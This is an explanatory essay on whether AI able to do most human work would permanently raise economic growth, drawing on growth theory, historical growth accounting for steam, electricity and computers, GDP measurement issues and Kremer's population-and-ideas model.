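# Would transformative AI cause a sustained acceleration of economic growth?

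## What a sustained acceleration of growth would mean

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the inflation-adjusted value of what an economy produces. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence able to do most human work would raise that growth rate and keep it higher for decades.

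The historical record suggests that transformative technologies do not cause a sustained acceleration of growth. Electric power, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived within the same 150 years, yet the American growth rate ended that period roughly where it began. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Anyone who expects AI to accelerate growth needs to explain why its effect would differ from that of computers.

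The economy may, however, have needed this whole run of inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published Jones's essay, raises this possibility in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist. In that case, growth would have slowed without those inventions, and AI might be the next one that keeps it at 2 percent. AI would then contribute a lot to growth without accelerating it, because acceleration means growing faster than in the past, not faster than the economy would have grown without AI.

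### Growth rates and doubling times

The broadest measure of output is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. It equals world population multiplied by average income (Davidson 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*). For small changes, GWP's growth rate is roughly the sum of the other two. If population grows by 1 percent and average income by 2 percent, GWP grows by about 3 percent.

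World growth therefore combines population growth, catch-up growth and frontier growth. Population growth raises GWP without making anyone richer. Poor countries can grow fast for a while by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere. Frontier growth is the growth of output per person in the most productive economies, which cannot grow by copying others. The 2 percent record is for frontier growth. An AI boom that only helped poorer countries catch up would raise GWP growth for some decades without changing the frontier rate.

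Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It is closely related to output per person, but the two can grow at different rates. Longer working hours raise output per person, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (National Academies, 2025) defines productivity growth as coming only from more effective use of inputs. If machines took over most work and people worked very little, output per hour would be almost meaningless, though output per person would still make sense.

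All these measures count goods and services at their market value and from a human point of view. Korinek opens *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's work, by asking "growth in what?", since economists designed GDP and its world equivalent around human beings. Growth is also not the same as welfare, and Davidson says that very fast growth would not necessarily be good.

Small differences in the growth rate matter because growth compounds. An economy that grows at an annual rate g (written as a decimal) doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

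| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 10 years (start = 1) | Output after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | about 700 |

### One-time gains and lasting changes in the rate

Much confusion about AI and growth comes from mixing up a rise in the level of output with a lasting rise in its growth rate. Suppose an economy would grow at 2 percent a year without AI, and AI lifts output 30 percent above that path, with the gain spread evenly over ten years. Growth would be about 4.7 percent a year for that decade, 2.7 points higher than without AI, and would return to 2 percent in the eleventh year.

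Economists call this a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its old rate. A level effect can be large. A permanent 30 percent gain in output puts the economy about 13 years ahead of where it would have been, and it stays 13 years ahead. A level effect can also raise growth sharply for a while. If the same 30 percent gain arrives over three years, measured growth exceeds 11 percent a year during that period, then returns to its old rate.

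The same first decade could be followed by different growth paths. In one, growth stays at 4.7 percent permanently. In another, the growth rate doubles every decade, to 9.4 percent and then to 18.8 percent.

| Path | Growth in each of three decades | Output after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2%, 2%, 2% | 122 | 149 | 181 |
| Level effect | 4.7%, 2%, 2% | 158 | 193 | 235 |
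| Higher constant rate | 4.7%, 4.7%, 4.7% | 158 | 251 | 398 |
| Rate that keeps rising | 4.7%, 9.4%, 18.8% | 158 | 390 | about 2,200 |

Output figures alone would not be enough to tell the three AI paths apart in the first ten years, even though the largest economy is more than nine times the size of the smallest after thirty. The argument therefore depends heavily on models of where growth comes from.

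A sustained acceleration is a rise in the growth rate itself that lasts for decades, whether the rate settles at a higher constant level or keeps rising. Published scenarios often don't meet this definition. In one scenario from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), AI raises output by 7 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percent a year, and growth returns to its historical trend of 2.07 percent from 2036. This is a level effect, because AI raises output without raising its long-run growth rate.

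Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is called superexponential. On the path in the table, the rate rises without limit, but output in any given year is still finite. In a more extreme form, called hyperbolic growth, output reaches infinity within a finite time. Suppose the growth rate rises in proportion to output, so that an economy twice as large also grows twice as fast. If growth starts at 2 percent a year, output doubles in 25 years, doubles again in 12.5, then in 6.25, and so on. These intervals add up to 50 years, and in year 50 the equation gives infinite output. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so such an equation can describe an acceleration only until something it leaves out, such as land or energy, limits growth.

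### Capital, labour and what connects them

To explain why growth might or might not speed up, economists start from a production function, a formula that relates the economy's inputs to its output. The two standard inputs are capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labour (the work people do). A third term, total factor productivity (TFP), covers the part of output growth that increases in capital and labour do not explain. Economists usually interpret TFP as technology and better organisation, but they calculate it as a remainder, so it also includes measurement errors.

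A common version of the formula is:

Y = A × [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP. The number a sets the weight of capital relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses a close variant in which technology multiplies capital and labour separately, so an invention can favour one over the other.

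When σ equals 1, the formula reduces to Y = A × K^a × L^(1 − a), and a becomes the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek put that share at 33 percent today; most of the rest is pay for work. In a competitive economy, the share also measures how strongly output responds to capital. With a capital share of one third, output rises by about a third of a percent for 1 percent more capital, about two thirds of a percent for 1 percent more labour, and 1 percent for 1 percent more TFP. So if TFP rises by 1.3 percent, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent in a year, output rises by 1.3 + 1 + 0.7, or 3 percent.

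Capital on its own runs into diminishing returns, which Davidson illustrates with laptops. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would benefit most would raise world output, and a second billion would raise it again, but by less. After ten billion, another billion would make little difference, because there are only so many people to use them.

How quickly the returns fall away depends on σ. Start with a capital share of one third, hold labour and TFP fixed, and multiply capital by ten:

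- If σ is 0.5, output rises by 43 percent, and no quantity of machines, however large, could ever raise it by more than 50 percent.
- If σ is 1, output slightly more than doubles. There is no ceiling, but each further doubling takes eight times as much capital.
- If capital and labour are perfect substitutes (σ is infinite), output quadruples, and the last machine adds as much as the first.

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, each input is essential, and the scarce one limits output. The same is true of tasks. A firm that designs products in an instant but waits two years for permits cannot make up for the wait with more designs. A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output.

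### Transformative AI and the 30 percent threshold

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is vague, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out, because it is far from obvious what would make a change "comparable". Karnofsky had recognised this problem and offered more concrete tests. One is whether AI can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages. Another is whether AI can do everything human scientists do in developing some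 other technology of that historical importance.

Later writers have tended to define the term by its economic effect. For Trammell and Korinek, AI is transformative once it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, require TFP growth of at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. Such definitions suit their purposes, but they make it true by definition, or nearly so, that transformative AI speeds up growth. A definition that leaves the question open has to start from what AI can do. Transformative AI is then AI able to do most of the work people now do, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Such AI could transform jobs, wages and political power while raising output to a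 much higher level but growth only temporarily. The definition's use of "most" rather than "all" matters because much of the dispute concerns the remaining work.

The 30 percent figure comes from Davidson, who asked whether GWP, which has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, could grow ten times as fast, and called that possibility explosive growth. Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), took up the question partly because a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, was using "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives GWP growth to 20 to 30 percent a year. There is a historical precedent for a tenfold increase, since world growth rose by very roughly that factor across the industrial revolution. *Explosive Growth from AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, keeps the convention and describes explosive growth both as 30 percent or more a year and as ten times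 the rate in today's frontier economies. The two descriptions do not quite match, because ten times a frontier rate of 2 percent is 20 percent. The 30 percent threshold is a round number with no special significance in growth theory.

Davidson says a decade of explosive growth would bring as much progress as the past century. That slightly overstates the change, since a century of 3 percent growth multiplies output by 19 and a decade of 30 percent growth multiplies it by 14, but it is roughly the right scale. Factories and homes in Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to adopt electricity. Davidson notes that at ten times the pace, they would have taken seven years.

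Explosive growth and sustained acceleration can each occur without the other. Three years of 30 percent growth would be explosive, but if growth then returned to 2 percent, the economy would be a little over twice as large and growing no faster than before. Conversely, a lasting rise in frontier growth from 2 to 4 percent would be a sustained acceleration but fall far short of explosive. Davidson includes a rise to 4 percent in the "standard story", the broad family of forecasts in which nothing dramatic happens. Yet over fifty years it would multiply output per person by seven instead of 2.7, and no comparable rise has occurred at the frontier in the past 150 years.

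Coey (2026) observes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that AI researchers and company heads tend to expect large effects on growth within decades or even years, while many economists regard bottlenecks in production as a serious constraint. The camps overlap, since Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth and argues mainly that weak links will delay the large gains. The camps disagree about whether AI would end the scarcity of human labour that now limits growth or only shift it to the work machines still cannot do.

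## World and US growth since 1820, through steam, electricity and computers

The idea that growth has been constant comes from one series, US output per person since about 1870. World growth has varied much more. The rate rose until about 1973, apart from a setback between 1913 and 1950, a period that included two world wars and a depression, and it has been lower since.

Average annual growth, in percent:

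| Period | World output | World population | World output per person | US output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–70 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1913–50 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 1950–73 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 1973–2000 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 2000–2025 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The figures up to 1973 are estimates by Angus Maddison, an economic historian who reconstructed national output for past centuries. The row for 1973–2000 combines his estimates with World Bank data, and the last row uses World Bank data alone.

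The early rows are the least certain. No official statistics fully covered the components of GDP before 1900, according to the documentation to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024), and Maddison's *The World Economy* (2003) gave no annual estimates for Africa before 1950. For many pre-industrial economies, researchers have to infer output from wages and the share of people living in towns. But the overall rise is clear. The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, finds that world output per person rose by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, an average of 1.3 percent a year, according to the University of Groningen's *The Maddison Project new 2023 update illuminates origins of modern economic growth*.

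American growth has stayed in a narrower range. It was near 2 percent between 1870 and 2000, varying from 1.6 to 2.5 percent, and has been only about 1.3 percent since then. If AI brought it back to 2 percent, growth would be faster than in the past 25 years but within the range seen since 1870.

US growth also looks much steadier per person than per hour of work, partly because Americans used some of the gains in hourly productivity to work shorter hours. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, report that US output per hour grew by 1.6 percent a year in 1890–1913, 3.3 percent in 1913–50, 2.7 percent in 1950–74 and 1.3 percent in 1974–90. Hourly productivity growth roughly doubled, stayed high for some sixty years and then fell back.

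The choice of 1870 as a starting date also matters, because it leaves out an earlier acceleration in Britain. Britain was the productivity leader for most of the nineteenth century, and the revised Maddison data in Our World in Data show the United States catching up in output per person only in 1880. Figures in Crafts and Woltjer show British labour productivity growing by 0.2 percent a year in 1760–1800, 0.3 percent in 1800–1830 and 1.1 percent in 1830–60. Growth in the leading economy therefore rose about fivefold shortly before the 150-year record begins. The record supports the claim that no later technology has produced a similar acceleration, but not the broader claim that technology never raises the growth rate.

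### How catch-up growth separates the two series

Catch-up growth allows world output per person to grow faster than US output per person. The effect was largest after the Second World War. Between 1950 and 1974, output per hour grew by 2.7 percent a year in the United States, 3.3 percent in Britain, 5.5 percent in France, 5.6 percent in Germany, 6.7 percent in Italy and 7.1 percent in Japan. Across Europe, countries that started poorer tended to grow faster.

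Some of this growth came from rebuilding after the war and some from moving people out of farming. Crafts and Woltjer cite an estimate that workers moving between sectors added 1.4 percentage points a year to growth in Italy, 1.2 in Spain and 0.9 in West Germany. An economy can make such gains only once. As the gap with the United States narrowed, growth in output per hour fell to 3.5 percent in Japan and 3.2 percent in Germany in 1974–90.

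Based on Maddison's totals, output grew by 5.2 percent a year outside the United States in 1950–73, compared with 3.9 percent inside it. Fast growth later moved to other countries, including China, where output rose twelvefold between 1973 and 2008 while world output roughly tripled. Historians have since revised Chinese growth downward, which implies that China was less poor in the 1950s than previously estimated.

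Average world growth can rise even when no country's growth does. Suppose rich countries produce 60 percent of world output and grow by 2 percent a year, while the others produce 40 percent and grow by 5 percent. World growth is then 3.2 percent. Once the faster-growing countries produce 60 percent of output, world growth is 3.8 percent, though every country is still growing at its old rate. When the poorer countries catch up, their growth slows and the world average falls back towards 2 percent, even though rich countries are growing as fast as before.

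The rise in world growth before 1973 is therefore weak evidence that new technology keeps speeding up growth, and the later slowdown is equally weak evidence that invention has run out. Slower population growth also reduced world output growth by 0.7 percentage points between 1950–73 and 2000–2025. The leading economies provide better evidence of how new technology affects growth.

### Measuring what a technology adds

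Economists call steam, electricity and computing general purpose technologies, because many industries can use them and each keeps improving and prompting further inventions. To estimate how much each one added to growth, they use growth accounting, which splits the growth of output per hour into the parts that come from different inputs and from total factor productivity (TFP). For a single technology, the calculation is:

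contribution = s × (growth of the technology's capital per hour worked) + w × (TFP growth in making it)

Here s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of that capital (engines or computers, for example). The weight w is the output of the industry that makes the equipment, or provides its services, divided by GDP. Some studies add a third term for spillovers, which are productivity gains that industries using the technology get beyond what they paid for.

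Both terms multiply a growth rate by a share of the economy, so a technology can improve fast and still add little while its share is small. In Britain from 1800 to 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, but income from steam engines was only 0.4 percent of national income. Multiplying the two gives less than 0.02 percentage points of growth a year.

Crafts and Woltjer bring together estimates for all three technologies:

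| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth of labour productivity (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.01 |
| | 1830–70 | 0.30 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
| | 1919–29 | 0.14, or 0.37 with spillovers |
| | 1929–41 | 0.20 |
| Computing and communications, US | 1974–95 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–12 | 0.64 |

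### Steam

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but steam had almost no effect on British growth for the next sixty years. By 1830 Britain had about 160,000 horsepower of steam power, no more than its water power, and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the capital stock. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates that steam added 0.02 percentage points to annual British growth in 1800–1830, 0.20 in 1830–50 and a peak of 0.38 in 1850–70. Railways contributed 0.26 points of that peak, more than twice as much as all the stationary engines in mills and mines.

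The delay arose because early engines worked at low pressure and burned so much coal that water power stayed competitive in many places. Engines of the early twentieth century used more than 90 percent less coal for the same power than those that preceded Watt's, but much of that saving came after 1840, with better boilers and higher pressures.

Crafts had no direct measure of TFP in steam power, so he estimated it from users' cost savings. In 1900 prices, one horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Multiplying the £3.9 saving by the 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910 gives about £38 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

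Even in the railway age, steam accounted for only about 24 percent of the growth in British output per person (1830–60), according to *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001). This estimate leaves out spillovers, which were probably larger after 1850, when better engines made it easier to concentrate production in big factories. Including them would raise steam's estimated contribution but make its effect look even later.

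### Electricity

Estimates for electricity vary far more than those for steam, mainly because of spillovers. In 2001, Crafts estimated that electricity contributed 0.98 percentage points a year to growth in American output per person in the 1920s, nearly half of the total. Crafts and Woltjer, using later research, estimate 0.37 points with spillovers and 0.14 without.

About 0.7 points of the higher figure are spillovers from a change in factory design. Older factories drove their machines from central shafts. Once each machine had its own motor, which took decades to become common, owners could rearrange the floor, move materials more easily and put up lighter single-storey buildings. The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright compared industries and found that TFP growth rose more in those that adopted separate motors faster. Their result implies that the motors added 2.4 points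 a year to TFP growth in manufacturing. Manufacturing made up about 30 percent of the economy, so Crafts counted roughly 0.7 points for the economy as a whole.

This kind of comparison can overstate the effect, because industries that were modernising for other reasons may have bought more motors too. Crafts deliberately chose upper bounds to see whether electricity could match computing even on favourable assumptions. He also applied capital shares from 1925, the earliest he had, to the whole period from 1899, although electricity's true share was smaller at the start. The lower estimates are probably closer for electrical equipment itself, but nobody has measured the wider effects well, and electricity may have brought gains in offices and homes that neither calculation includes.

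American TFP grew fastest in the decades when electricity spread, but industry data do not support crediting electricity with the whole surge. TFP in electric utilities rose by 5 percent a year between 1899 and 1941, faster than in any other sector, yet utilities accounted for only 5 percent of national TFP growth. Most of the growth came from a wide range of other industries. Crafts and Woltjer conclude that a succession of dominant technologies cannot explain the long-run path of TFP.

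### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth accounting later suggested that computers had been raising productivity all along. The standard estimates, by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, count hardware, software and communications equipment together. Crafts reports that, on these estimates, the technologies contributed 0.68 percentage points a year in 1974–90, half of the 1.36 percent growth in US output per hour. They contributed 0.87 points in 1991–95 and 1.79 points in 1996–2001, when output per hour grew by 2.43 percent.

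From 1996 to 2001, this equipment earned 6.3 percent of national income, and the amount of it per hour worked grew by roughly 16 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 1.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. The industries making the equipment added another 0.77 points, because they had a weight of 2.5 percent and their total factor productivity (TFP) grew by about 31 percent a year. Neither steam nor electricity ever improved nearly that fast.

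Computers sped up growth for only about a decade. The later estimates in the table above show their contribution falling by more than half after 2004. Productivity growth also fell, with US output per hour rising by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half the 1995–2004 rate (Syverson 2026, *Understanding AI and Productivity*). On this evidence, the computer boom was closer to a large one-time rise in the level of output than to a sustained acceleration.

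Electricity boosted growth sooner after its introduction than steam did, and computing sooner still. Steam made its largest contribution 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent, and electricity made its largest about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Within two decades of the microchip's appearance in 1959, computing was adding more to growth than steam ever had. AI might be even faster, but three cases are too few to establish a trend.

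### From past waves to AI

The argument from history is that AI will probably do no more for growth than earlier technologies, which left the long-run US growth rate unchanged. Growth accounting attributes to them at most about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, for nine years. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's point that many past innovations also automated some of the work of producing new ideas, for example through better scientific instruments. This strengthens the argument, because it means that AI's ability to help with research does not by itself set it apart.

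The usual reply is that growth might have slowed without those technologies, as Jones also suggests in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) argues that new ideas are getting harder to find, and that an economy with only the steam engine or only electricity would soon have run into diminishing returns. In this account, each new big idea arrived in time to keep the trend going, and AI might do so for another fifty years.

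Jones presents this reply as the pessimistic view, though people sometimes use it to defend optimistic forecasts, and it is compatible with both. Suppose growth without AI would fall to 1 percent. Growth would stay at its historical rate of 2 percent if AI added 1 point, but would double to 4 percent if AI added 3. The past growth rate combines the contribution of new technologies with the growth that would have happened without them, so it is not enough to predict how much AI will add.

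There is some evidence that computers offset a slowdown. Between 1974 and 2012, the industries that produce computing and communications equipment contributed 0.43 of the 0.79 percentage points of annual US TFP growth, according to Crafts and Woltjer. All other industries together contributed 0.36 points, which is weak by the standards of the postwar decades. Without computers, TFP growth might have been less than half what it was.

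It might also have been higher than that, because growth accounting measures a gross contribution. Some of the money and talent that went into computers would otherwise have gone into something else. Crafts notes that his method cannot establish how much faster productivity grew because of computing, since that would require a model of the economy without computers. The claim that past inventions kept growth from falling is plausible, but no one has demonstrated it.

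A technology's contribution to growth is its capital's share of national income times that capital's growth rate, and these two factors are a more useful basis for comparing AI with earlier technologies. In the late 1990s, computer capital grew 16 percent a year but earned only 6.3 percent of income. A technology whose capital grew as fast but earned 50 percent of income would by itself add 8 percentage points to annual growth. Explosive growth of 30 percent would still need other sources, but the 1.5-point record for past waves would no longer be a guide.

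In his 2025 talk, Jones notes that the share of GDP paid for computers rose from about 2.5 to 3.1 percent in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 2 percent. People bought far more computing, but its price fell faster than the quantity rose. AI could likewise become cheap, abundant and a small part of the economy. Or it could take over so much of the work that now earns wages that its share of GDP keeps growing, which has not happened with any earlier technology.

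The argument from history depends on the first of these outcomes. It is a good reason to expect AI's measured effect to start small, since every new technology starts with a small share. It is a much weaker forecast of what happens if AI can do most work, because none of the three earlier technologies could. Jones, who has spent much of his career studying the 2 percent trend and admits to a pessimistic bias, still describes a continuation of that trend as the worst case for AI.

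### What GDP misses

All these comparisons rely on GDP, which has known faults. To measure real growth, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If a computer costs the same as last year's model but is twice as fast, a simple price index shows no change, and the growth figures omit the improvement. Hedonic pricing partly corrects this by estimating what buyers pay for features such as speed and memory, and treating a better machine at the same price as a price cut.

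The choice of pricing method makes a large difference for individual products. In 1989–94, official American statistics, which used hedonic prices for computers, showed computer prices falling 8.8 points a year faster than official British statistics, which did not. Yet Crafts calculates that hedonic pricing raised the estimated contribution of computing by only about 0.2 points a year, because computers were a small part of the economy. The correction still affects how computing ranks against earlier technologies, because nobody has comparable price indices for steam engines or electric motors. Without it, computing before 1995 would look about as important as early electricity, though still well ahead of steam.

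GDP also misses most of the benefit of new goods, because a product that did not exist last year has no earlier price to compare with. An antibiotic that saves a life, for example, enters GDP at the price of the pills. GDP would likewise capture little of AI's main benefit if that turns out to be longer and healthier lives. Conversable Economist raises this possibility and says such a benefit could matter more to people than AI's effect on total growth.

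Goods that become cheap also count for less in total growth, because statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending. If AI services make up 2 percent of spending and their quantity grows by 50 percent a year, they add 1 percentage point to growth. If falling prices cut their share to 1 percent, the same increase in quantity adds only half a point. The lower weight is partly justified, because a price reflects what buyers will pay for one more unit, and someone who already has plenty of computing gains little from more. But GDP leaves out the difference between what people pay for a good and the most they would have paid, which can be very large when the good is nearly free.

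Measurement errors can also make growth appear to accelerate when it did not. Current estimates put British TFP growth in 1800–1830 at 0.37 percent a year, as Crafts and Woltjer explain. Earlier historians believed it had jumped to 1.45 percent, which fitted the idea of an economic "take-off". They had used an unsuitable price index, and early measures of industrial output had given too much weight to cotton, the fastest-growing industry. Judging AI's effect on the whole economy from software or data centres would risk the same mistake.

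These faults could hide an acceleration caused by AI only if the error grew. If statisticians have always missed half a point of growth a year, official figures are too low but would still show a rise in growth. To hide a rise in overall growth from 2 to 4 percent, statisticians would have to understate growth by 40 points a year in an industry that makes up 5 percent of output. If the problem affected 20 percent of output, 10 points would be enough, only slightly more than the gap between British and American computer prices. So if AI mainly improved the quality of services such as medicine, teaching and legal advice, where quality is hard to measure, official figures could miss a good part of a moderate acceleration.

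Noise can also hide the trend for a few years at a time. US productivity appeared to surge and then drop back during the Covid pandemic, but Syverson considers most of that movement spurious, a result of changes in which people were working and how intensively firms used their equipment. One or two strong or weak years would therefore not be enough to show whether AI had raised the trend.

Explosive growth would be much harder to miss. If true growth were 30 percent but measured growth were 3 percent, statisticians would be understating growth by an average of 27 percentage points a year across the whole economy, including housing, food, vehicles and electricity, where they can count physical quantities. The main exception would be growth confined to things that people hardly buy, such as computation that AI systems use among themselves. That could expand enormously with little effect on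 GDP, but economic growth would not have accelerated in the sense of providing more goods and services for people.

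## Population, ideas and accelerating growth before the twentieth century

For most of history, average income stayed near subsistence, and world output grew mainly because population did. Population growth sped up over thousands of years. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) puts the rate at about 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, 0.07 percent from then until 1600, and 2 percent in the 1960s.

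The economist Michael Kremer explained the rise with a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people. The loop matters for AI because machines that do research might one day take the place of the extra people.

### Kremer's model

The model starts with a farming economy in which output depends on technology, people and land:

Y = A × P^(1 − m) × T^m

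Y is output, A is technology, P is population and T is land. The exponent m is land's share of output, which Kremer puts at about one third on a generous estimate. Land is fixed, so T is a constant. In units that make it equal to 1, output per person is:

y = A × P^(−m)

If m is one third, doubling the population without improving technology cuts output per person by about 21 percent, because more people share the same fields.

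Kremer then adds an assumption from Thomas Malthus. Whenever income rises above a certain level, population grows until income has fallen back, and whenever income drops below that level, population shrinks. Better technology therefore leads to more people, not richer people. For y to stay constant, P has to rise in proportion to A^(1/m), which in growth rates means:

growth of P = (1/m) × growth of A

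With m at one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people.

The remaining assumption concerns where technology comes from. Kremer supposes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention also costs the same whether ten people or ten million go on to use it, and one farmer's use of a better plough design does not stop another from using it. Economists call ideas non-rival for this reason. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them:

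growth of A = g × P

Here g is research productivity per person. Combining the last two equations gives:

growth of P = k × P, where k = g/m

Population grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so its growth is hyperbolic. Written as a differential equation, this is dP/dt = k × P². Dividing both sides by P² shows that 1/P falls by the same amount, k, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/P is zero, P is infinite. Starting from a population P₀, the solution is:

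P(t) = P₀ / (1 − k × P₀ × t)

The denominator reaches zero after 1/(k × P₀) years, which is one divided by the starting growth rate. For a population that starts out growing at 0.5 percent a year, this takes 200 years.

The table shows these 200 years for a world that has 1 billion people in 1827 and whose growth rate rises by 0.5 percentage points with each additional billion. The actual figures are interpolated from Kremer's data up to 1977 and United Nations estimates after that.

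| Year | Population in the model (billions) | Growth per year in the model | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1827 | 1 | 0.5% | about 1 |
| 1927 | 2 | 1% | 1.9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 2% | 4.2 |
| 2002 | 8 | 4% | 6.3 |
| 2027 | infinite | infinite | 8.3 (in 2026) |

This simple equation fits world population well for 150 years and then fails completely. If population had instead grown at a constant 0.5 percent a year, it would have reached only 2.7 billion by 2027.

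Kremer argues that his equation applies to everyone who shares ideas, not to each country separately, so populous countries need not be the most advanced. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but Belgians use inventions from all over the world. Extra people could reduce total invention by making everyone poorer and therefore less inventive, but on Kremer's figures this would happen only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. Even then the effect would be temporary, because income in the model always returns to the same level.

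### How Kremer tested it

Kremer used 37 observations reaching back to one million BC to test whether larger populations went on to grow faster. Population size would not predict population growth if technology improved at a rate that didn't depend on the number of people. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth 0.52 percentage points faster, with a standard error of 0.03, and population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. Kremer also estimated the exponent on population instead of assuming it was 1, and got values from 0.9 to 1.4.

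The 92 percent figure depends mostly on a handful of twentieth-century observations, which have both the largest populations and the fastest growth. When Kremer gave more weight to observations that cover longer periods, the figure fell to 62 percent.

Knowledge might instead have accelerated by itself, with each discovery making the next one easier whatever the size of the population. Kremer calculates that this effect would have to be extremely strong to produce the historical pattern. The doubling of technology after the Second World War would then have made its growth rate eight times as high, but no increase close to that size occurred.

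A more original test compares regions that lost contact with each other. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had linked the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. Kremer assumes that these regions began with similar technology and population density. The larger regions would then have had more inventors, and should have had more advanced technology when Europeans re-established contact.

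| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technological development as by land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australia had hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the odds of this ranking occurring by chance at 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

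Those odds assume that land area could affect technology only through the number of people. But a larger landmass also tends to have more kinds of climate and more wild plants and animals that people can domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference. The model also fits the population densities poorly. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer needs a value of k more than six times the one from the population data, and the model then predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the actual figure. The comparison is still useful because it does not depend on the industrial revolution, but with only five regions it cannot separate the effect of population from that of geography.

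### How falling fertility broke the loop

The simple model assumes that population adjusts at once to any improvement in technology. Real populations can only grow so fast, and this limit eventually lets incomes rise. From the equation for output per person:

growth of y = growth of A − m × growth of P

Suppose m is one third and population cannot grow by more than 2 percent a year. Population growth can then offset technology growth of up to about 0.67 percent a year. If technology improves by 1.5 percent a year, income per person rises by about 0.8 percent a year even with population growing at its maximum rate.

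In a fuller version of the model, Kremer assumes that people have more surviving children as they escape poverty, but fewer once they are well off. Rising income then speeds up population growth for a while and later slows it, as in the demographic transition, the shift from high to low birth and death rates. The slowdown also raises income growth, which increases from 0.8 to 1.3 percent in the example if population growth drops from 2 to 0.5 percent.

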